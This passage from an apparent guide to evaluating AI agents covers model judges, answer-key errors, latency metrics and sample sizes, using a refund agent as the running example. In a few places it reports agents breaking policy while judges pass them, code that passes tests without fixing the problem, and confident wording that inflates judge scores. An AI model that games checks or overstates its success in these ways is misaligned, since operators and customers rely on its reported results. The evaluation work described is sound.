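- Sufficiency: is the source strong enough for the claim? A customer's comment on the help page can't support a promise of a refund.

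An answer can pass all three probes and still be wrong if the shop's policy document is out of date. The shop also can't use its returns policy to verify a claim like "I've refunded your $60", so it would need the record check as well. The probes are language models, so someone has to measure how often they make mistakes.

### Human reviewers

Researchers usually measure other graders against human verdicts, even though human reviewers sometimes disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 runs by agents operating smartphones. Two to four students reviewed each run, judging only whether the agent had completed the task. Two reviewers of the same run agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

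Human review is also slow. At five minutes per conversation, grading 100,000 of the shop's conversations would take more than 8,000 hours. A shop can have people grade a sample, but a service that wants to grade every conversation will need a model judge.

### What misleads a model judge

The order in which a model judge reads two answers can affect its verdict. Judges also tend to favour longer answers and, in some cases, answers from their own model. *BabelJudge* (2026) covers additional biases specific to agents. A judge may prefer the longer of two traces even if the extra steps achieve nothing, and may overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a wrong value in a call, such as 600 instead of 60 in the refund agent's trace. *BabelJudge* tests for these weaknesses by damaging a correct trace in a known way, so the right verdict is known.

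A confident closing message is especially misleading. Advani gave five judge models a balanced set of 295 τ²-bench runs and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt left out the closing message, listed things to check or included the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may well do better.

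Im's more recent experiment used 2,160 runs of airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a run twice, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of runs. Having a judge grade a run again is therefore a poor way to check its verdict.

Two people also labelled 120 of Im's runs. In 11 of them, the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade any change, for example by politely cancelling a reservation that wasn't eligible for cancellation. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the setup, and giving it the policy document or the full transcript didn't help. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

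A rule with no language model caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the rule used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for. But the shop could write a similar key for some of its live requests. Ordinary code can show that many refunds are not due by checking the delivery date against the 30-day limit.

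### How often judges agree with people

Judges do much better when someone has written criteria for each task. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on personalised tasks, found 97% agreement between its judge and people on whether 100 runs had succeeded. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges worked from notes listing each task's subgoals, and agreement was very high, though the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Wang and colleagues' judges, which had no human-written notes for each task, matched the human labels on 76–91% of runs, depending on the method and the model.

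A simple prompt with 48 screenshots from the run was the most accurate judging method with three of the five models, so more elaborate methods were not consistently better. Giving the judge only the final screenshot reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 7 percentage points with the four models tested.

Judges also differ in strictness. Wang and colleagues found that one model mostly rejected good runs while another mostly accepted bad ones. In *iOSWorld* (2026), one alternative judge rejected 27 runs that people had accepted, out of 128, while every other judge erred more often by accepting runs that people had rejected. Switching judges can therefore change an agent's measured success rate even if the agent stays the same, so a claim about accuracy should name the judge and its version.

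Agreement percentages can be misleading when most runs have the same outcome. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model judge with a rule-based check of whether agents' answers rested on the results of their tool calls. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, which sounds respectable. But the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the rule only 20.9%. Two graders who accepted answers at random at those rates would agree on 0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 75.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

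kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By comparison, kappa was 0.94 for *iPrefBench* and between 0.84 and 0.92 for *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*.

Even a decent kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. For that, a tester needs all four counts, which *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents that must follow set procedures, provides for 120 traces:

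| | Expert passed the run | Expert failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the run | 23 | 10 |
| Judge failed the run | 4 | 83 |

The judge and the expert agreed on 106 of 120 traces (88%), with a kappa of 0.69. The judge was right about 83 of the 87 runs it failed. But 10 of the 33 runs it passed were bad, and an operator who publishes a success rate is relying on the passes. The judge may do worse on new runs, because the developers also used these traces to refine it and only one expert labelled them.

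### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, the success rate can be corrected. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed pass rate − share of wrong runs passed) / (share of right runs passed − share of wrong runs passed)

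Suppose a judge passes 80% of the refund agent's runs. The shop also had people grade a sample of runs, and found that the judge passes 95% of correct runs and 40% of wrong ones. The agent's true success rate is then (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. In 1,000 runs, about 727 would be correct. The judge would pass about 691 of those and 109 of the 273 wrong ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

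With this judge, an agent that always failed would score 40% and a perfect one 95%, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 5.5. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge of this kind overstates low success rates and understates high ones. Here, rates below 89% are overstated and rates above it are understated. If the shop's agent really did handle 95% of requests correctly, the judge would report about 92%, and a true claim of 95% would appear false.

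The corrected figure depends heavily on the judge's error rates. If the judge passes 90% of right runs rather than 95%, the true rate in the example is 80% instead of 73%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in these error rates as well as sampling error in the test runs. In one of their examples, where a judge passes 90% of right runs and 30% of wrong ones, narrowing the interval to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled cases, even with an unlimited number of test runs.

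Weak judges make the problem worse, because the formula divides by the difference between the two shares. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a small difference greatly magnifies calibration errors. If a judge passes 60% of right runs and 50% of wrong ones, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the result. If the shares are equal, the verdicts contain no information about success and the formula fails.

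Reusing error rates from another agent is also risky. According to Lee and colleagues, the correction still works when the new runs include more failures than the calibration sample, but only as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Suppose an update makes the refund agent sound more confident without making it more accurate, and the judge now passes 60% of wrong runs instead of 40%. The observed pass rate rises from 80% to about 85%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives a success rate of 83%. The agent appears to have improved by 10 points, but its true rate is still 73%. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies this problem by having the same judges grade different versions of agents on software and customer-service tasks.

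Operators often report a judge's error rate beside the agent's success rate without adjusting the success rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which compares a judge's verdicts on a live ordering agent with human review of the transcripts, argues that operators should adjust the quality they report for the judge's miss rate. That seems right, because few buyers will make that adjustment themselves.

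### When failures are rare

A good judge can still produce many false alarms if the agent rarely fails. Suppose the refund agent fails 2% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of failures and only 2% of good runs. Out of 10,000 runs:

- 200 are failures, of which the judge flags 180 and misses 20;
- 9,800 are good, of which the judge flags 196.

The judge flags 376 runs, but 196 of them (52%) are good. The shop would also see an apparent failure rate of 3.8%, nearly double the real rate. A judge that passed every run would catch no failures, yet it would agree with people slightly more often (98% of the time, against 97.8%).

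The formula recovers the true success rate of 98% in this example, but it can't identify which flags are false. A person has to read the 376 flagged conversations to find those, though that is far less work than reading all 10,000. The correction also becomes very sensitive to the share of good runs that the judge wrongly flags. If that share is 3% but the shop believes it is 2%, the estimated failure rate will be 3.1% instead of 2%. People would need to label thousands of good runs to tell whether the share is 2% or 3%.

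### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

A program can check a database without making errors of judgement, but its score can still be wrong if the answer key is wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed τ-bench's tasks by hand and corrected the answer keys for 24 of the 50 airline tasks. One key expected the agent to give a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the passenger changes or cancels the reservation, and this passenger wanted to do neither. An agent therefore had to break the policy to pass the task.

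Other keys included charges for bags that should have been free, or the wrong names on a booking. Some accepted only one of several valid results, such as a booking with no checked bags when three free bags would also have been fine. Not every correction would change a grade. One mainly removes unnecessary searches from the key, which don't change the database.

Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote vague customer instructions, which they found in 31 of the airline tasks. They then tested three models on the original and revised versions:

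| Model | Original airline tasks | Revised airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first, so a buyer choosing between these models by their original scores might have picked the wrong one. The instructions changed along with the keys, so the comparison can't show how much of each rise came from the keys alone.

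Another remedy is to drop the faulty tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists a best accuracy of 58.8% on all 50 airline tasks and 83.1% on the 26 clean ones. The clean tasks may also be easier, which would account for some of the difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses only the 26 clean tasks for its main results.

Cuadron and colleagues found that τ²-bench reused the original airline and retail tasks without correcting their errors, so some of the disagreement that Im and Advani found between judges and the database may be due to errors in the answer keys. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, a blog post by a company that sells evaluation tools, a third version in 2026 included more than 75 task fixes.

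Anthropic recommends checking that two experts independently reach the same verdict on a task, which would probably have exposed many of these errors earlier. It also says that when no strong model ever passes a task, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent. Looking for tasks that no model passes would miss the $150 certificate, because a careless agent could pass.

### Code that passes its tests

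An answer key can also be correct but too narrow. SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real problems from open-source software projects and grades their code by running tests. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the projects' maintainers would accept code that passes these tests.

Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 code changes written by agents. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason.

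They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, to adjust for maintainers rejecting code that was once good enough. An agent with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. This is the judge correction again, with the assumption that maintainers never accept bad code. If they sometimes do, the agents' true rates are lower.

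After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test-based score on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had passed code that didn't work. The gap was similar when METR counted as accepted any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptance, so fussiness over final details probably doesn't explain it.

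The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid solution. Maintainers looked at a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found this mistake in only one problem.

The reviews were not entirely realistic, since the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks and might have recognised some of the old human changes. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have narrowed it. But the tests alone don't support a vendor's claim that its SWE-bench score is the share of problems its agent can solve.

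## How is an agent's responsiveness measured?

A customer who asks the shop's agent for a refund waits several times in one conversation. Suppose the agent writes "Let me check your order" one second after her message, and then nothing appears while it looks up the order. At six seconds it begins a real answer, and at nine seconds it finishes by asking her to confirm the refund. She does, and the payment processor records the refund 40 seconds after her first message. That gives five different measures of responsiveness:

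| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first output | Customer sends a message | Any words appear | 1 second |
| Time to first answer | Customer sends a message | The useful part of the reply begins | 6 seconds |
| Gap between outputs | One piece of the reply arrives | The next piece arrives | 5 seconds at worst |
| Time per turn | Customer sends a message | The reply is complete | 9 seconds |
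| Time to finish the task | Customer sends her first message | The refund is on record | 40 seconds |

The shop's claim that its agent "starts replying within three seconds" is true of the first measure but not the second. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Ultravox, a real voice agent that opened with filler such as "Let me check on that" in 88% of scenarios. It started speaking after 3.88 seconds, called its first tool after 6.01 seconds and reached the answer after 8.40 seconds. The tools in this test replied instantly, so a real order lookup would add to the wait.

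Models that reason before they answer create a similar gap. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore separates the time to the first token (a word or part of a word), which may belong to the reasoning, from the time to the first token of the answer. Results also depend on where the timer runs. A timer next to the model measures only queueing and prompt processing, while one on the customer's device also includes delays from the network and any security filters. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), a working draft, warns that results aren't comparable unless testers state which timer they used.

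### Chat, voice and unattended work

In chat, the customer wants the answer to begin soon and then to arrive at least as fast as she can read. MLCommons (2026), an industry body, sets limits on both in MLPerf Inference, its benchmark for systems that run models. In the interactive test of the open model GPT-OSS 120B, 99% of replies must start within two seconds, and later tokens may take up to 15 milliseconds each. A less demanding test allows three seconds and 80 milliseconds. Even at 80 milliseconds per token, text arrives at about nine English words a second, faster than most people read.

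But time per token is an average over the reply. A 200-token reply could freeze for two seconds in the middle and still meet the 15-millisecond limit if the other tokens arrived every 5 milliseconds. The limits also cover only a single model call, and the refund agent may need two or three calls before it has anything useful to tell the customer.

Phone callers notice much shorter delays. In the human conversations that *TurnBench* (2026) uses as a reference, people began taking their turn a median of 151 milliseconds before the other speaker finished. No system that kept its false alarms within the benchmark's limit came close to this. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) sets looser limits, counting a reply as early if it comes within 0.2 seconds and as late from 2.75 seconds, or from 4 seconds if the agent had to call a tool. By these rules, Gemini 3.1 Flash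 Live was on time in 89% of turns, compared with 33% for a system that chained three separate models (Parakeet, Gemma and Kokoro). *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice agents on calls about utility bills and found median delays between 1.62 and 5.28 seconds.

When an agent works overnight, nobody is waiting for its first words, so the time it takes to finish the task matters most. IBM defines an agent's latency as the time from the submission of the task to the final output. The model's speed alone can be a poor guide to this. Artificial Analysis leaves out tool time, but in half of the ten applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), tools and other parts outside the language model accounted for most of the running time. If tools take eight minutes of a ten-minute job, doubling the model's speed saves only one minute.

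### Availability

A monitor that only checks whether a connection opens will miss calls in which the agent then fails to respond. In *VAmoS Bench*, an earlier test with bank customers, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) made 300 calls to an agent built from Nvidia models. In 33 of them, the connection opened but the speech component failed before the agent could greet the caller. The researchers counted those 33 calls as failures in the agent's results and reported a connection rate of 89%.

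A monitor that waits for the greeting can also be too lenient, because an agent can greet the caller and go silent later. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, one system went silent partway through 381 of 1,065 conversations. In 68% of those cases, the caller's last turn was under five words long, often a simple confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct". The shop's customer could approve her refund and then hear nothing more.

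The agent also depends on the chat provider, the model's host, the order database and the payment processor. If each is available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent, all four are up together only 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). That allows nearly three hours of downtime in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes for a single service. The total would be lower if outages overlapped, for example because two of the services share a data centre. Since every supplier could meet a 99.9% target while the agent misses its own, the shop needs evidence about complete refunds to support its 99.9% claim.

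### Why averages mislead

Suppose 98 of 100 replies start after one second and the other two after a minute. The median is one second and the average is 2.2 seconds, so the agent meets a target average of three seconds. But if it receives 10,000 messages a month, 200 replies will take a minute to start. Testers therefore report tail latency, the response time that only the slowest few per cent of requests exceed, such as the 99th percentile. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of 136 works, warns that a low average can hide long stalls and calls for reports to include the tail latency, the load on the system and the events that start and stop the clock.

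The headline figures from Artificial Analysis don't show how slow the slowest requests are. For each type of single-request test, it takes the median of the requests in a run, then averages those medians over five days. Nearly half the requests in every run could become much slower without changing the result. The figures are acceptable for comparing the typical speeds of model hosts, but they can't support a claim about the speed 99% of customers experience.

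Percentiles also can't be averaged. If the 99th percentile is 2 seconds on a Monday with 10,000 messages and 30 seconds on a Sunday with 1,000, their average of 16 seconds doesn't describe the two days together. For this reason, Meyer and colleagues recomputed their percentiles from all of an agent's calls. A tester needs many timings to estimate the 99th percentile, because only ten requests in 1,000 are slower. *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), an individual's draft proposal, requires at least 1,000 requests for this percentile. A probe that runs once an hour makes only 720 requests in a 30-day month.

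### How delays build up over a task

A delay that is rare for one model call can be common for a whole task. If 1% of calls take over ten seconds, the chance that a task with 20 calls contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If each call independently has a 1% chance of being slow, an agent that makes 200 calls has an 87% chance of at least one slow call. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports that some coding sessions are that long. It describes a test of how many coding agents a computer system can serve at once. The test has three service tiers for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 95% of calls must begin to return output within ten seconds in the slowest tier, five in the middle tier and three in the fastest. A system could pass the slowest tier and still keep an agent waiting more than ten seconds on ten of its 200 calls.

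The 18% figure is correct if slow calls are independent, but an overloaded server tends to slow many calls in a row. In the extreme case, where either all 20 calls in a task are slow or none are, only 1% of tasks contain a slow call, but those tasks take at least 200 seconds. Calls also differ in how long they typically take. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that later calls take longer in agents that operate a computer, because each prompt includes the history of all the earlier steps.

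When calls run in sequence, their average delays can be added, but their percentiles can't. Suppose a task makes 20 calls in sequence, and each takes 2 seconds, except for a random 1% that take 12. The average task takes 42 seconds and the 99th percentile is 60, because very few tasks have more than two slow calls. Multiplying the slow time by 20 would give 240 seconds, which is far too high. When calls run in parallel, the task waits for the slowest one, so with five parallel calls, a slow call delays about 5% of tasks. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) points out that published timings of single calls don't capture this effect.

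Tasks can be slow even when each call is fast. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) attributes the slowest tasks mainly to agents that keep calling models and tools without making progress. Limiting the number of steps would help such an agent more than a faster model would. In the same tests, queueing made up as much as 69% of the total delay at the highest request rate. An agent that responds quickly in a test on a quiet night may therefore be slow during the shop's January sale.

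### Three errors in latency tests

**Leaving out runs that time out makes an agent seem faster than it is.** Suppose 90 of 100 requests get a reply in 2 seconds and the tester gives up on the other 10 after 60 seconds. Without those 10, the average is 2 seconds. Counting each as 60 seconds raises the average to 7.8 seconds. Even that is too low, because the replies might have taken much longer or never come. A tester can avoid guessing by recording these runs as "more than 60 seconds" and reporting percentiles. The median is then 2 seconds, and the 99th percentile is more than 60 seconds.

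In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the fastest system, Gemini Live 3.1, took 4.25 seconds to reach an answer but gave no response in 22 of 100 scenarios. The slowest took 10.12 seconds and always responded. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) also leaves unanswered samples out of its delay figures, but it reports the share of samples with a response beside them, so readers can see how many were excluded. Since November 2026, Artificial Analysis has counted a failed request as an output speed of zero. This works because zero is the worst possible speed, but it would not work for waiting time, where a zero would make a failure look like an instant reply.

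**Waiting for a slow reply before sending the next request.** Engineers call this coordinated omission. Suppose a tester plans to send one request a second for ten minutes. The agent normally replies in half a second, but it freezes for one minute and then answers everything that is waiting. A tester who waits for each reply sends one request at the start of the freeze and no more until it ends:

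| | Tester waits for each reply | Tester keeps to the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 541 | 600 |
| Requests delayed by the freeze | 1 | 60 |
| Average delay | 0.6 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 99th percentile | 0.5 seconds | Over 50 seconds |

Both testers measured the same agent, but the one who waited for each reply would report that it easily meets the three-second claim. Waiting is the right way to imitate one customer, who usually reads a reply before writing again, but the shop's other customers keep arriving even when her reply is late. Gaikwad requires test software to support a mode in which slow replies never delay later requests.

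Artificial Analysis runs its tests from a single Google data centre region in the central United States, and acknowledges that this may favour some providers. For a chat reply that takes several seconds, the extra network time to a customer in Australia is usually small, but it matters more in a phone conversation. Availability can differ much more between locations. If a network fault cuts off customers in Europe, a tester in Iowa will record no outage. This is one reason AgentStatus sends its probes from homes in many countries.

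A provider might also recognise a well-known tester and serve it faster, for example by reserving hardware for its requests. Artificial Analysis forbids this, and it compares results from its main account with those from separate accounts that look like ordinary customers.

### Time per successful task

An agent can respond faster by reasoning less, checking fewer records or giving a shorter answer, but this can make its answers less accurate. Anthropic, for example, reduced reasoning effort in 2026 to cut delay. MLCommons therefore requires systems in its speed tests to reach set accuracy scores. *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) explains that MLCommons' newer benchmark for agents does the same, so that a system can't win by cutting answers short.

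OpenAI's GPT-Live 1 was the fastest of the fourteen voice agents in *VAmoS Part Deux*, with a median delay of 1.62 seconds, and it completed 39.2% of calls. Grok Voice took 2.64 seconds and completed 44.7%, though the margins of error overlap. An agent built with the Pipecat framework was faster than Grok Voice, at 1.96 seconds, but completed only 17.3%. A buyer who chose by speed alone could end up with one of the least accurate agents.

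One way to combine speed and accuracy is to ask how long a successful result takes, including failed attempts. If someone notices every failure and tries again, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the success rate. Therefore:

time per success = average time per attempt / success rate

An agent that takes two minutes per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time needs 2 / 0.60 = 3.3 minutes per success on average. One that takes three minutes and succeeds 95% of the time needs 3 / 0.95 = 3.2 minutes, so it is slightly faster overall. It is also much more predictable. If every attempt takes exactly the average time, then after six minutes the two-minute agent has made three attempts and still hasn't succeeded on 6.4% of tasks, while the three-minute agent has made two attempts and hasn't succeeded on only 0.25%.

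These figures leave out the time it takes to notice a failure. If a person spends one minute checking each attempt, the times per success rise to 5.0 and 4.2 minutes, and the slower agent's lead grows.

Failures often go unnoticed. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, the simulated callers considered their goal met on 2,072 calls, but 54% of those calls failed verification. Suppose the shop notices only half of its agents' failures. The two-minute agent then looks faster, taking an average of 2.5 minutes before the shop considers a task done, compared with 3.1 minutes for the three-minute agent. But a quarter of the tasks it appears to have finished are wrong, compared with less than 3% for the other agent.

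Retries may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the median agent had a mix of passes and failures across three attempts on only 45 of the 100 tasks. The background noise changed between attempts, so repeats under identical conditions would probably have agreed more often. If the two-minute agent always fails on the same 40% of tasks, retrying will never complete them and a person will have to take over.

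The average time per attempt must also include failed attempts, which may take longer. If the two-minute average covers only successes and each failure takes ten minutes, the time per success is 8.7 minutes. Some failures also can't be fixed by trying again. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop has to recover that money as well as refund the right customer.

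## How many runs does a trustworthy result need?

The refund agent may fail on a request and later succeed on the same one. Any measured success rate is therefore an estimate, and the number of runs needed depends on the claim it has to support. Fifty runs can distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. Supporting a claim that fewer than one refund in 100 goes wrong takes about 300 runs without a failure. Detecting that an update has made an agent three percentage points worse can take thousands of runs.

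### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request ought to produce the same reply every time.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a Qwen model wrote about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

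The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. One customer's reply therefore depends very slightly on how many other people are using the server, which matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. But in a separate test, the modified software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

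An agent's runs would differ even if the model's outputs were identical, because its surroundings change too. The order database may time out once and work the next time, or an item may sell out between two runs. Pan and colleagues list timeouts and changes to a tool's data format among the causes of failure. In many tests the customer is also a language model, which words its replies differently each time.

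Small differences between runs grow because each step builds on everything before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same coding agent on a problem from Django, an open-source web framework. Both runs used temperature zero, and their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. Across the paper's experiments, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, scores varied most on complex tasks spanning several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make.

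Testing at temperature zero is a poor way to deal with variation between runs. It didn't reliably reduce the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, and one model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Unless the operator also runs the agent at temperature zero for customers, the test measures the agent under different settings from the ones they use.

### An interval for 50 runs

If runs are independent and each has the same chance of success, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is:

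standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured success rate and n the number of runs. Suppose the refund agent handles 47 of 50 different test requests correctly. Then p is 94% and the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 87.4% to 100.6%.

The usual confidence interval for a success rate relies on an approximation that works for large samples. With small samples, the interval can extend above 100%, which is impossible for a success rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 data points, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

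One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval. It contains every possible true rate p that lies close enough to the measured one:

|0.94 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 50)

The standard error now comes from the candidate rate instead of the measured one. For 47 successes in 50 runs, the interval is 83.8% to 97.9%. It includes the advertised 95% but also 85%, so the test is consistent with the advertisement but doesn't confirm it. If an agent really succeeds 95% of the time, narrowing the interval to two points either way takes about 460 runs, and narrowing it to one point either way takes about 1,800.

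A test confirms that an agent handles *at least* 95% of requests only if the whole interval lies above 95%. An agent whose true rate is exactly 95% will almost never pass, however many runs it gets. If its true rate is 97%, about 800 runs give it an 80% chance of passing. A vendor that wants independent confirmation should therefore advertise a somewhat lower figure than its agent achieves.

### When no run fails

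Suppose the tester is looking for refunds to the wrong customer and finds none in 50 runs. The standard error formula gives zero, which would imply certainty. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making 50 clean runs very unlikely. If each run fails with probability q, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

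(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 / n

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.0%, at 95% confidence. For a shop that issues 10,000 refunds a month, that could mean up to 100 sent to the wrong person. One failure in the 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

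### Ten runs of 20 tasks are not 200 observations

These formulas all assume that the runs are independent. If a tester writes 20 tasks and runs each ten times, the 200 results still cover only 20 tasks, and repeating them won't reveal whether the tester happened to choose easy ones.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty:

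variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance within a task / runs per task) / number of tasks

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. For example, if an agent's chance of success varies evenly from 0% on the hardest tasks to 100% on the easiest, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6.

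| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, one run each | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 tasks, ten runs each | 200 | 7.1 points |
| 20 tasks, 1,000 runs each | 20,000 | 6.5 points |
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 3.5 points |

Here, running each of 20 tasks ten times is as informative as running 50 different tasks once each. No amount of repetition would make the 20 tasks more informative than 60 different tasks run once each. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a similar test with 20 runs per task. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 results as independent gave 2.5.

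Repeating the runs does help if the claim is only about those 20 tasks. The variance between tasks then doesn't matter, and the standard error for ten runs of each is 2.9 points. Such a claim might suit a company that wants to automate 20 fixed routines. The shop's claim is about whatever its customers ask, so its tasks are a sample of those requests.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in real benchmarks too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. The paper gives a standard error of 1.9 points, calculated across tasks, but treating all 10,140 runs as independent would give 0.5. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of runs, and the gap is too small to show which model is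 better.

Different tasks can also be too alike to count separately, such as five rewordings of one refund request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test where many questions shared a passage. Mistakes of this sort seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small.

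### Detecting a three-point drop

Comparing two versions of an agent takes many more runs than measuring one, because both results are uncertain and the difference between them is usually small. Suppose the old version succeeds 55% of the time and the new one 52%. If the tester gives each version its own set of independent tasks, the number of runs needed is:

runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

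= 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2496) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point drop. Larger drops take far fewer runs to detect, about 390 per version for a fall from 55% to 45%. Results also vary less when success rates are near 100%, so detecting a fall from 95% to 92% takes about 1,060 runs per version.

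The tester can save runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. This removes the effect of tasks that are easy or hard for both, and it saves more runs the less often their results differ. Two unrelated agents with success rates near 50% would get different results on about half the tasks. If the old and new versions differ on only a quarter of them, about 2,200 tasks are enough, with one run per version on each.

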